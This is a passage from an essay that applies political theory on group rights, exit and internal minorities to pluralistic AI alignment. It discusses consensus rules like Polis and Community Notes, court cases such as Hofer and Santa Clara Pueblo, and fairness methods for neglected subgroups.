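More people agree with the first statement, but the second scores higher because the formula gives the group of 20 as much influence as the group of 80. Polis lets groups form from people's opinions, but then gives each group equal influence regardless of its size.

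Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used this rule in 2023 to write principles for a language model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that they recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample that resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had not heard of generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on rules for a chatbot and submitted more than a thousand rules of their own, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries. Polis found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 people. (That makes 1,094, which is more than the stated number of participants.)

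The researchers ranked the statements by consensus and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. The score is the product of each group's share of support, so it cannot be larger than the smallest share, and every statement that qualified had the support of at least 72 percent of each group.

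This explains why the result left out the distinctive values of Group B, the smaller group. The rule also excluded any of the larger group's values that Group B did not share. Under a proportional rule, Group B, with 35 percent of the people, could have claimed 33 of the 95 ideas if its members had agreed on what they wanted.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large reduction for disability, which the public's principles emphasised. But its answers resembled Americans' political opinions slightly less than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 points for every group from very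 liberal to very conservative. The researchers think this is because the public's principles stressed impartiality, which led the model to decline political questions more often. Letting the public choose a model's principles therefore does not necessarily make the model's opinions match the public's.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the chosen principles governed the model's behaviour towards everyone, including people who disagreed with them. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it did not turn the drafting over to the public. Huang and colleagues had recommended showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, since people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project took this approach and had people rank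 actual answers.

Community Notes, which the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, rewards agreement without sorting people into groups. Volunteers rate proposed notes, and the algorithm, which X has published, fits a formula to their ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u measures how generous rater u is, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale. The algorithm infers these positions from the ratings alone. The last term accounts for cases where people at one end of the scale like a note and people at the other end dislike it. The remaining term, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their position, and the note appears only if i_n is high enough.

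In a simplified example, 90 raters are at +1 on the scale and 10 are at −1. One note appeals to 90 percent of the raters at +1 and 10 percent of those at −1, so 82 percent of all raters like it. Another appeals to 80 percent of each group. The first note is slightly more popular, but the second does better because i_n reflects predicted approval at the midpoint of the scale, which is 50 percent for the first note and 80 percent for the second.

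With a continuous scale, nobody has to decide how many groups there are, and people in the middle do not have to join a side. But a single scale captures only one kind of disagreement. If it mostly separates left from right, it does not protect a religious minority whose members are on both sides. An accurate note may also fail to appear because people at one end of the scale reject it. Meta still adopted X's algorithm as the starting point for its own notes in the United States in 2025. That year, X began letting AI programs write notes, but people's ratings continued to determine which ones appear.

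### Thresholds, clusters and vague principles

These rules do little for very small minorities. With five places, 19 people who agree on everything cannot claim any of them. A developer can lower the threshold to ten people by increasing the number of places to ten. Another option is the Droop quota, which requires more than n/(k + 1) people for each place, or 17 people instead of 20 with five places. Becker and colleagues proved that the core exists under that quota too.

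Probabilistic methods have no such threshold, but they rarely give small groups the reply they want. If 3 percent of people want a particular reply, an assistant that matched the population would give it only 3 percent of the time, even to those people. Max-min training could do more for them, but only if the developer or a clustering algorithm had already identified them as a separate group.

The consensus score in Polis depends on the number of clusters, which the clustering algorithm cannot settle by itself. An analyst or a setting in the software has to determine it. Suppose that a group of 40 could equally well count as two groups of 20:

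| Statement | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Consensus with two groups | The 40 as two groups of 20 | Consensus with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 60% | 0.54 | 100% and 20% | 0.18 |
| Q | 72% | 72% | 0.52 | 72% and 72% | 0.37 |

P scores higher with two groups and Q scores higher with three, even though no votes have changed. A fixed cut-off also becomes stricter as the number of groups rises. To reach 0.723, a statement with equal support in every group needs 85 percent support if there are two groups and 90 percent if there are three.

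Under every rule, the outcome depends on which options people can choose from. A cohesive group cannot get a reply chosen if nobody has written it, and in most training data, language models write the candidate replies. Zhang and colleagues found that model-written replies vary much less than people's preferences do, so a proportional choice among them may still leave out what a minority wants. Letting people submit their own statements, as Polis does, largely solves this problem for principles, though moderators still decide which statements to keep.

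Rules that require agreement across groups also favour statements too vague for anyone to oppose. The public's constitution includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities" and the one that is "as smart as possible". Huang and colleagues take the high level of agreement as a sign of common ground. That may be partly right, but even people who want quite different behaviour would widely agree with general statements.

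In the grieving user's case, if Polis found blocs A and B as its two clusters, X would score 0.75 × 0.45, or 0.34, and Y would score 0.25 × 0.55, or 0.14, both far below the cut-off of 0.723. A principle such as "be respectful" would pass easily, but it wouldn't help the model choose between the two replies, because both are respectful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

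## The right to leave a group

Being able to leave a group matters when the group can make rules for its members, as a church, a tribe or a self-governing colony can. Many political philosophers would let such groups run themselves in ways they would not accept from a state, provided that members are free to go. Members of the cohesive groups that voting theorists describe do not have to leave, because anyone who changes their mind can vote differently next time.

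### Kukathas's archipelago

Kukathas, who denies that groups have rights, relies on the freedom to leave more heavily than most. He pictures a free society as an archipelago, in which, as Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, society is the sea and associations are the islands. Each island sets its own rules, and people who will not follow them must leave. This is meant to serve people who want to live by beliefs they never chose, as well as people who value choice. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, quotes Kukathas as calling the right to leave "the individual's only fundamental right". All other rights, on his view, either derive from it or are granted by the community.

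The right to leave demands little of a community, which may not enslave its members or hold them by force but owes them no schooling, no information about life elsewhere and no help with leaving. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) discusses Kukathas's example of Fatima, a wife and mother who does not want to live outside her village. Kukathas considers her free because nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she does not know that she could. He admits that the society he proposes would tolerate female genital mutilation and the physical oppression of women, and would leave many children "at the mercy of their groups". He accepts this because he thinks liberals should be very reluctant to let a state decide what is right for people with different moral standards.

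Baccarini and Perhat change the example so that Meliha lives in a similar village and hates it. In one version, she does not know that women live differently anywhere else. In another, she knows, but she would probably die on the journey, and if she survived she would lack the skills to earn a living. Nobody coerces her in either version. Kukathas could reply that leaving always means giving something up, and that an employer who raises a worker's pay gives her more to lose by resigning but does nothing wrong. But a pay rise makes staying better without making the worker's other options worse, whereas Meliha's community has made hers worse by keeping her ignorant and unskilled.

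### Which costs a state should reduce

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry sorts the costs of leaving a group by what a liberal state can and should do about them. Intrinsic costs are part of leaving itself. A Catholic who leaves the church loses its sacraments, and no government can replace them. Associative costs arise when other people use their own freedom, for example when former friends stop visiting. A state could perhaps force them to keep visiting, but it shouldn't. External costs are losses that the group has no right to impose, as when an employer dismisses a worker for leaving the employer's church. The state should prevent these losses or make up for them.

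On these terms, Barry lets groups be as autocratic as their members will tolerate. In a chapter reprinted in Matravers and Pike's *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (2003), he allows a church to expel people who disobey it, but not to inflict "gratuitous losses" on those who leave. The categories can be hard to apply. If every shopkeeper in a village belongs to the same church and refuses to deal with someone who has left it, each refusal alone looks associative, but together they take away the person's livelihood.

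Fagan thinks the usual accounts of exit allow for outright prohibitions and for threats such as banishment, but overlook cases where leaving would destroy a person's sense of who they are. He draws on Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindustani communities in the Netherlands. Dutch law lets these women divorce, but they grew up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that marriage makes a woman an adult. Parents who took a daughter back would also face disgrace. Fagan asks, "Exit into what?" Most of these losses are intrinsic or associative in Barry's terms, so the state can do little about them directly, but it can still protect a woman from violence while she stays, which a right to leave doesn't do.

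### Okin's objection

Susan Moller Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) argues that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, sometimes against their will, and learn to doubt their own judgment. These practices give women reasons to leave but also deprive them of the means. Women are therefore less able than men to use the right to leave, even when both formally have it. Okin adds that many women do not want to choose between their culture and fair treatment, and that a right to leave offers them only that choice.

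Kukathas has a reply to the point about upbringing. According to Fagan, he holds that freedom depends on whether people may act on their preferences, regardless of what those preferences are or where they came from. This answers the point only by defining freedom so that upbringing doesn't matter, and it doesn't help a woman who wants to leave but has no money.

A more interesting reply is that ties nobody would want to break can keep people in a group. The record of Kukathas's *Exit, freedom, and gender* (2012) opens with an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a Javanese noblewoman, who wrote that she could shake off the old traditions but not her love for the parents to whom she owed everything. A state can pay for schools and refuges, but it cannot make leaving as easy for people who love their families as for people who don't.

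Anne Phillips's *Autonomy, Coercion, and Constraint* raises a different worry, that governments easily ignore women they regard as captives of their culture. She cites French research from 1995 on girls who wore headscarves to school because their parents insisted. In return, the girls could go out alone and continue their education, and most gave up the headscarf a few years after leaving school. Complying helped them acquire the means to leave. A ban can end that bargain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Cécile Laborde's finding that keeping headscarves out of French public schools encouraged parents to move their daughters to religious ones. This evidence counts against clumsy remedies more than against Okin's objection, since the girls benefited from the schooling that Okin says many women lack.

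### Colony property and Amish schools

Two court cases show how much a person's ability to leave a group depends on money and education. The Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and hold all property in common. A colony in Manitoba expelled members who had joined another church, and they sued for a share of the assets they had helped build. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court ruled against them. The majority regarded the colony as "merely an arm of the church" and held that its members had agreed to own nothing. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to give up a religion, which is nearly impossible for someone who would have to start again with nothing.

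The rule gave members who stayed a tax advantage. Thurlow decided that they were entitled only to subsistence, so they owed tax on the value of their keep and not on the colony's profits.

In Barry's terms, losing the fellowship of the colony is an intrinsic cost, but losing the product of decades of work seems to be an external one. But paying every leaver a full share could force the colony to sell its land, which would end communal life for everyone else. A smaller payment, enough for housing and training, would give leavers a real chance without forcing a sale.

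Canadian courts have been more willing to regulate how a colony expels people. In 1992, the Supreme Court of Canada considered another Hutterite dispute, in which a colony had expelled members without notice. Three young people who supported them were not even warned. According to Alexi's *The courts may not intervene in religious matters*, courts stay out of questions of doctrine but will act when civil or property rights are at stake, and the colony could not expel members without giving them a fair chance to respond. That protects people who want to stay, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to leave and cannot afford to.

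In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court sided, on grounds of religious freedom, with Amish parents who had withdrawn their children from school after eighth grade, at 14 or 15. Wisconsin required attendance until 16. The state argued that children who later left the Amish would be badly prepared for life outside. The court answered that it had seen no evidence of this, and that practical farm training and a habit of hard work would serve them well anywhere.

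Staying off welfare is a low standard, because a former member may meet it and still be shut out of most professions. Justice White, who agreed with the result, pointed out that some Amish children might want to become physicists or ballet dancers. Justice Douglas objected that only one of the three children had testified about her own wishes.

Kymlicka argues that religious groups violate liberal principles when they withdraw children from school so that they will not be "tempted to leave the sect". Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, replies that raising a child in any culture implants that culture, so the Amish are doing nothing unusual. She is right that no upbringing is neutral, but withholding an education differs from shaping what a child wants because it may leave the child unable to act on a later change of mind.

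### How departures affect those who stay

*Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) traces the right of exit to a market model in which dissatisfied customers can always go elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman examined that model in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a firm or an organisation can leave, or they can complain or work for change from inside, which Hirschman called voice.

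Leaving can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. When the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their most effective critics. The same can happen in a value bloc. Suppose bloc B from the earlier example sets a default for its members by majority vote, and Y beats X by 22 to 18. The supporters of X need to persuade three people to reverse the result. If eight supporters of X leave, the remaining ten will have to persuade seven.

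The threat of leaving can also make leaders listen. If bloc B's budget is proportional to its membership, losing eight of its 40 members would cost it a fifth of its money, so its leaders have a reason to compromise before those members leave. If the budget instead comes from a fixed census figure, the leaders keep all of the money and no longer face those opponents. Hirschman thought that loyalty helps because it keeps unhappy members in the group long enough to argue.

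For decades, emigration to the West removed likely opponents of the East German government. But Hirschman argued in a later essay that the sudden flight of thousands through Hungary in 1989 helped bring the people who remained onto the streets, where some chanted that they were staying.

Having a lot to lose by leaving a group also hurts people who never intend to leave. In 1989, Okin used Hirschman's ideas to explain power within marriage, where the partner who would lose less from a divorce tends to get their way.

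### Leaving a group that an AI has assigned

Kukathas argues that a group's rules should be tolerated because members accept them by staying. Unlike Meliha, who knew which village she lived in, someone an AI system has placed in a value bloc may not know the bloc exists. If they don't, their staying in it doesn't mean they accept it.

In another way, this group is much easier to leave. It involves no sacraments or relatives and usually no common property, so the intrinsic and associative costs of leaving are close to zero. Nearly all the remaining costs are external ones that the developer creates and could remove. An exit right in this setting is an effective ability to leave at a bearable cost, and it has four requirements.

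Users must be able to see which group the system has assigned them to. A page that lists remembered facts, such as "has two children", is not enough if it omits that the system also treats the user as a religious conservative.

People must be able to change or refuse the group they are assigned to, and the refusal has to last. In max-min training, for example, someone who opted out of a group would be back in it after the next round of sorting unless the system recorded the refusal and applied it.

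People who leave a group need an AI that serves them well even if they belong to no group. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5.1's predictions were only slightly less accurate without a demographic profile, but Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell by almost half. A developer could make up for some of the loss by letting users state their preferences directly.

Finally, they must be able to take their history elsewhere. A user who has spent years teaching an assistant how they work, and would have to start over with a competitor, faces a milder version of the former Hutterites' problem.

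### Ratings that stay behind

None of this removes a person's past ratings from a trained reward model. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly for each comparison, so every parameter ends up reflecting many people's choices. Deleting the original record afterwards does not change the parameters.

The earlier reward model, fitted only to bloc B, scores Y above X by 0.20. If four supporters of Y leave, the bloc is evenly divided, and a model fitted to the remaining members would score the two answers equally. The existing model would still favour Y by 0.20, so the preferences of the four would still affect the scores for a bloc they had left. Refitting the reward model would not be enough, because the assistant has already learned from the old one and would also need further training.

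Developers can remove data with less computation if they split it into parts and train a separate model on each. They then have to retrain only one model after a deletion, but each model learns from less data.

People who leave a group may not always be entitled to have their ratings removed. A person who resigns from a party does not undo the votes they cast at its past conferences. But those votes settled particular questions, while a reward model may go on representing the group on questions first asked after the person left. That is a good reason to refit group models regularly on current members' ratings, and to avoid describing an old model as what the group thinks now.

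### What assistants and European law provide

The companies behind the main assistants have built controls for what an assistant remembers, and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union rights over data about them. Together they meet the four requirements unevenly:

| Requirement | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by early 2026 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| See the assignment | Users can read saved information, but not every inference | A right of access, which can cover inferences about an identifiable person |
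| Change or refuse it | Users can delete memories or turn memory off | Rights to correct data and, in many cases, to object to profiling |
| Good service without a group | The assistants work with memory off, though with less context | Consent is not valid if refusing it brings a penalty, but the law sets no standard of quality |
| Take history elsewhere | Users can download their conversations | A right to a machine-readable copy of data the person provided |

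The controls work best for facts that an assistant has saved. Turning memory off does not stop a model from guessing a user's religion from a name or a turn of phrase within one conversation. If the system discards that guess after replying, there may be nothing to disclose when the user later requests access.

Age is the closest thing to a group assignment that users can inspect. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users were under 18 and applying stricter settings to them. Users can check whether their account has those settings, and an adult misclassified as a minor can reverse the decision with a selfie or an identity document. This meets the first two requirements, but correcting an error means handing over more personal data. None of the three assistants had a comparable page for inferred religion or politics.

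European law is stricter about data that reveals someone's religion or political opinions. A company usually needs explicit consent to process such data, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to information that reveals these things indirectly. A developer that sorted European users into religious blocs without asking them would take a serious legal risk. Sorting them by taste in humour or tolerance for blunt language would be much less risky, even if those clusters predicted their values better.

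Erasure is the weakest part of the right to leave a group. People can ask a company to delete their ratings, but the right to erasure covers a trained model only if the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that whether a model does depends on the case. A reward model fitted to thousands of people's pooled choices may well contain no personal data.

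The right to data portability is also limited, because regulators interpret it as covering what people typed and did, but not the profile a company inferred from it. This limit may help someone trying to leave a group. Anthropic and Google have offered tools that import a summary written by the user's previous assistant. If that summary describes the user as a devout conservative, the new assistant starts with the same label. Importing raw conversations is safer, though a new system could draw the same conclusion from them.

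## Dissenters inside a recognised group

Many people who object to their group's rules want to change them rather than leave. In *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, the philosopher Leslie Green (1994) gave the name "internal minorities" to people inside a recognised group who dissent from it or whom its rules disadvantage. Avigail Eisenberg and Jeff Spinner-Halev later edited a collection of essays about them, *Minorities within Minorities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists religious dissenters, sexual minorities, women and children among those at risk.

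Recognising a group can make its dissenters worse off. When a group gains control over schools, family law or land, its existing leaders usually exercise that control. They have a reason to exaggerate how much members agree, because appearing united strengthens the group's case for special treatment.

### Women and the people who speak for them

Okin's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997) made this an objection to group rights in general. One of its examples, described by the Diversity Reading List, is the French government's decision to let thousands of immigrant men bring more than one wife into the country, although French law prohibited polygamy. The policy was meant to respect the immigrants' culture, but it followed the wishes of the men even though their wives bitterly opposed polygamy.

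Parekh's summary of the argument in *Varied Moral World* is that a minority's self-appointed leaders, almost always male, should not be its only spokesmen. In a 2001 talk with the same title as the essay, Okin suggested that a group seeking official recognition in a liberal society should first have to make its marriage and divorce laws equal. She also pointed to a double standard. Many countries had signed the UN convention on discrimination against women with reservations based on culture or religion, but none had entered such reservations to the earlier convention on racial discrimination.

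Okin wanted younger women who had not been "co-opted" to take part in negotiations about group rights. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, thought this sounded like "divide and rule". The criticism is fair, because an outsider who decides which women are independent enough to consult largely determines the answer. Consulting women of all ages would avoid that problem and keep most of what Okin wanted. Kukathas, in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism conflict, but gives multiculturalism precedence.

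### *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*

The best-known legal case about internal minorities came from the Santa Clara Pueblo, a small tribe in New Mexico. Under a 1939 ordinance, men who married outsiders could pass membership to their children, but women who did so could not. Julia Martinez, a member, married a Navajo man in 1941. The ordinance also barred outsiders from joining, so her husband could not solve the problem by becoming a member.

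Their children grew up on the reservation, and the trial court found that they were, for all practical purposes, culturally Santa Claran. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, the children could not vote in tribal elections, hold secular office or inherit their mother's home, and they would have no right to stay on the reservation after her death. When the tribe refused to change the rule, Martinez and her daughter Audrey sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribes to deny anyone the equal protection of their laws.

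| Court | Winner | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| District Court, 1975 | The Pueblo | Its people should decide which values their survival depends on |
| Court of Appeals, 1976 | Martinez | The tribe's interest in the rule did not justify treating the sexes differently |
| Supreme Court, 1978 | The Pueblo | Federal courts could not hear the case |

The Supreme Court never decided whether the rule was unlawful discrimination, because it held that the tribe was immune from such suits and that Congress had deliberately limited federal courts under the Act to reviewing a tribe's detention of a person. Anyone with another complaint could go to a tribal forum, which at Santa Clara was the tribal council that had passed the ordinance.

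People who read the case as about self-government stress that a tribe of about 1,350 members can hardly govern itself if outsiders decide who belongs. The district judge wrote that overruling a tribe on membership would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it". People who read the case as about sex equality reply that the rule was a poor guide to cultural identity, since it excluded children who had grown up in the Pueblo because only their mother was a member. The Court of Appeals also noted that the rule was recent.

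The rule's recent origin weakens the claim that it protected a tradition, but not the claim to self-government, because a self-governing people may adopt new rules. The two readings also answer different questions, since someone can consider the rule unjust and still deny that a federal court should correct it.

The Pueblo eventually corrected its membership rule. *Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule* (2012) reports that members voted overwhelmingly for a change, and Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title IV* (2025) records that the council repealed the ordinance in December 2014. Children born since then can qualify through either parent, if the council approves.

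People born earlier with only one member parent have to apply. Santa Clara Pueblo's *Tribal Enrollment Code* (2026) requires them to state, among other things, how well they speak Tewa and whether they have ever disobeyed the council. If the old rule excluded several generations of a family, the applicant must first win admission for each earlier generation, even for relatives who have died. The council need not give reasons, and no court can review its decision. Successful applicants first become conditional members, who cannot vote in tribal elections.

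This history partly supports both sides. The tribe changed its rule without a federal order, but not until 36 years after the ruling, when a child of the Martinez marriage could have been over 70. The people whom the old rule excluded still depend on the council's discretion.

### Protections that strengthen restrictions

Kymlicka responds to the problem by accepting external protections and rejecting internal restrictions, but the Pueblo's power over membership is both, because it keeps outsiders from deciding who belongs and also let the council exclude the children of some women.

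A protection can also make a restriction more harmful to the people it affects. Reserving land for members shields a tribe from richer buyers, but it also means that someone denied membership may lose a home as well as a vote. The more valuable the protected goods are, the more power the group's leaders gain from deciding who may share them.

Halley objects that Kymlicka rules out only restrictions that a group intends and treats predictable side effects as weak and indirect threats to freedom. This matters because leaders seldom announce that they want to restrict anyone. A council could sincerely adopt a membership rule to save scarce land, and it would affect Audrey Martinez in the same way as a rule intended to restrict her.

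Kymlicka thinks national minorities ought to respect their members' rights but is unwilling to impose this on them. A possible compromise is to make self-government conditional on a bill of rights. The Indian Civil Rights Act came close to that, but after 1978 a member in Martinez's position could not enforce it in any court outside the tribe.

Other theorists, including Seyla Benhabib, Monique Deveaux and Sarah Song, would start with the people affected by a practice and give special weight to what women say about it. This can reveal disagreement that leaders have hidden, but it does not settle who makes the final decision if the leaders listen but change nothing.

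### When the reformer is also the oppressor

Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, thinks feminist critics pay too little attention to who would carry out the reforms. He argues that a state which has oppressed a group for generations cannot suddenly announce that it will protect the group's members from one another. Letting members vote in national elections does not solve this, since the majority can outvote them on their own laws.

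His second reason is that when an oppressor imposes a reform, people may give up in despair, or defend the old practice more fiercely because it has become a symbol of their identity. His main example is Shah Bano, an Indian Muslim whose husband divorced her after more than 40 years of marriage and claimed that Muslim law obliged him to support her for only three months. India's Supreme Court ordered him to keep supporting her, offered its own interpretation of the Koran and called for one civil code for all religions.

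Many Muslims saw the judgment as an attempt to absorb them into a Hindu culture, and large demonstrations followed. In 1986 parliament passed a law to reverse it. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 2001, but read it as requiring a husband to make fair provision for his former wife's future. In Egypt, by contrast, a mostly Muslim legislature gave women the right to leave a marriage, with little protest. The two countries differ in many ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

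The Indian case also shows how hard it is to know what a community wants. Spinner-Halev reports that some Muslim women's organisations supported the court, although the court's opponents were louder. A government that assumed the demonstrators spoke for all Muslims would have overlooked those women.

Spinner-Halev would allow intervention even in an oppressed group when it systematically violates its members' basic rights to physical security and subsistence. For lesser wrongs in family law, he wants the state to stop choosing which religious authorities interpret the law and to insist that the community elect people to decide it. He also wants the state to give women schooling and training so that they can press for change themselves. Elections are a promising remedy for women, who are about half of most communities, but they would do much less for ten dissenters in a bloc of 40.

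His argument about Native Americans also depends on whether they can leave their tribes. He considers leaving comparatively easy, but under the Pueblo's current code, people who renounce their membership have 30 days to move out of their homes on Pueblo land and can never re-enrol.

### Dividing authority between group and state

The legal scholar Ayelet Shachar tries to avoid choosing between leaving group leaders alone and overruling them. *The Puzzle of Interlocking Power Hierarchies* (2000) describes a "paradox of multicultural vulnerability", in which a policy that reduces inequality between groups increases inequality within a group. Shachar's proposed remedy is joint governance, which divides a single area of law between the group and the state. *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), also by Shachar, calls these two authorities "non-monopolist power centers".

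Family law, for example, does two jobs. It determines who belongs to the group or is married, and it distributes property and duties. Shachar would leave the first job to the group and give much of the second to the state:

| Matter | What the group decides | What the state decides |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the Santa Clara Pueblo | Whether Audrey Martinez belongs | Whether she is owed benefits such as educational loans |
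| Jewish divorce in Israel | Whether the marriage has ended in religious law | How the couple divide their property |

When a group and the state share authority, a member who gets no remedy from one can turn to the other at agreed points. Shachar's *Transformative accommodation* describes her preferred version of this arrangement, in which the group and the state compete for the loyalty of people who belong to both. Leaders who treat women badly would risk losing influence over them, and so would have a reason to reform.

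Spinner-Halev replies that if the tribe paid Audrey Martinez, she would have some money but would still not belong to it. He also doubts that a US court has the moral authority to order a tribe to pay her. In Israel, a Jewish woman needs her husband's consent to a religious divorce, and Spinner-Halev thinks husbands might withhold it more often if divorce cost them more. Whether they do probably depends on when the state divides the couple's property. If it does so only after the religious divorce, a husband can keep his money by refusing consent, but if it can do so first, refusing gains him much less.

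*Transforming Transformative Accommodation* (2024) examines maintenance suits that Palestinian-Muslim wives brought in Israel's sharia and civil family courts. Shachar's model predicts that contact with the state will change the minority's law. The study argues that the influence can run both ways, so a state that shares authority should expect its own law to change too.

Authority over an AI system that follows a community's norms could be divided in a similar way. Suppose a religious council runs an assistant for its community. The council could decide how the assistant explains the religion's teaching on marriage and whether a religious divorce is possible. It would not control what the assistant tells a wife about civil divorce, her share of the property or where to find help if her husband is violent. She could also ask for an answer that isn't bound by the council's rules, without the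 council's permission or knowledge.

Some developers already limit what an intermediary can control. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, businesses can restrict what the assistant does for their customers, but it should still tell them what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere. It should also direct them to emergency services if a life is at risk.

Competition between authorities might work better in software than in law, since asking a second question is much easier than starting a second lawsuit. But it helps only people who know they can ask. Somebody also has to decide what each authority covers, and a council may well object that any information about civil divorce undermines its teaching. Spinner-Halev's caution applies if outsiders have harmed the community, because a foreign company that rewrites the community's rules could look like another harmful outsider.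 Even on his account, physical safety and subsistence should stay outside the council's control.

### A bloc's average can hide its dissenters

A divided remit does little for dissenters if the assistant's training has already overlooked them. Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of an assistant for a bloc of 40 people. The first gives 30 members a satisfaction of 0.8 and the other ten 0, for an average of 0.6. The second gives everyone 0.55. A developer who compares only bloc averages would choose the first version and overlook the ten members at 0.

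If every other bloc averages more than 0.6, max-min training makes the same choice. Counting individuals is not enough to prevent this either, since the first version produces a total satisfaction of 24 and the second only 22. The rule also has to take account of how satisfaction is spread:

| Measure | First version | Second version | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | First |
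| Average of the worst-off quarter | 0 | 0.55 | Second |
| Lowest individual | 0 | 0.55 | Second |
| Average of square roots | 0.67 | 0.74 | Second |

The square-root measure gives extra weight to improvements for people who are badly off. It is less extreme than looking only at the worst-off person, because large enough gains for others can still outweigh those improvements.

Dissenters can also disappear from the training data, because a bloc's pooled labels can look the same whether the bloc contains ten firm dissenters or 40 people who all lean mildly towards the same answer. A language model that answers for the bloc may then reflect even less of the disagreement within it.

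### Searching for neglected subgroups

Computer scientists had studied a similar problem in automated decisions about people, such as hiring. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu pointed out that a system can pass a fairness check on race and another on sex while treating some combinations of the two very badly. Suppose 25 black men, 25 black women, 25 white men and 25 white women apply for a job. A program that accepts all the black men and white women but rejects all the black women and white men still accepts half of each race and half of each sex.

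Their remedy, subgroup fairness, checks every subgroup that a chosen kind of rule can pick out from the recorded attributes. For each subgroup, it requires that

share of the population × gap from the overall rate ≤ γ

where γ is a limit that the developer sets. Training works like a game between two programs. An auditor looks for the subgroup that breaks the limit by most, a learner adjusts the decisions to reduce that violation, and the two repeat these steps.

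An auditor can apply the same test to satisfaction in the bloc of 40. The ten dissenters are a quarter of the bloc, and their satisfaction is 0.6 below the average, so the product is 0.15. With a limit of 0.05, the auditor would report a violation. Two dissenters would make up only 0.05 of the bloc, and their satisfaction would be 0.76 below the average, so the product would be 0.038 and the assistant would pass. Multiplying by the subgroup's share keeps tiny samples from causing false alarms, but it gives very small minorities little protection.

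Subgroup fairness has other drawbacks. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 59,049 subgroups, because a rule can require each attribute, exclude it or ignore it. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the subgroup with the worst violation can take far too long in difficult cases, so auditors use shortcuts that may miss it. Stricter fairness limits also tend to make decisions less accurate overall.

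The auditor can search only among recorded attributes, which is the most serious weakness for dissenters. If the bloc has 20 men and 20 women, and five of each are dissenters, both sexes average 0.6, so a check by sex finds nothing. People who differ from their group only in their beliefs are the hardest to find this way, unless the developer records those beliefs.

Later methods bring parts of this approach into preference training. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, gives more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst. The developer still has to name the groups, so the method can miss dissenters inside one of them. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), by Yao, Cai and colleagues, addresses disagreement inside a group more directly, by estimating how common different beliefs are among the members and training the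 model to give answers that suit each belief. In a bloc split 30 to 10, the model then keeps the smaller side's view instead of averaging it away.

### The Habermas Machine

Dissenters can also state their own objections. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a language model could use such objections by training one to write statements that a small group could accept. When they secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input, those members were more likely to reject the statement. The model's output evidently depended on what individuals had written, and people could tell when it did not represent them.

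The team's larger study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, introduced the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group, usually about five people, wrote an opinion on a question about British public policy. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a statement. The members then wrote critiques, which the system used to revise the statement.

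The vote gives a minority little protection. If four of the five members rank the same draft first, that draft wins however the fifth member ranks it. The fifth member can influence the result mainly by writing an opinion and then a critique.

The experiments had 5,734 participants in all. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Members' views also moved closer together after the mediated process, which did not happen when people only exchanged opinions. The researchers compared the texts numerically and found that the revised statements had incorporated critiques from the minority. They repeated the process in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population and got similar results.

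Support for the majority's position nevertheless grew during the discussions. Some dissenters may have found the majority's reasons convincing, and others may have given way once the statement acknowledged their concerns. A statement can include a minority's objection and still recommend what the minority opposes, so the critique's inclusion is weak evidence that dissenters gained anything substantial.

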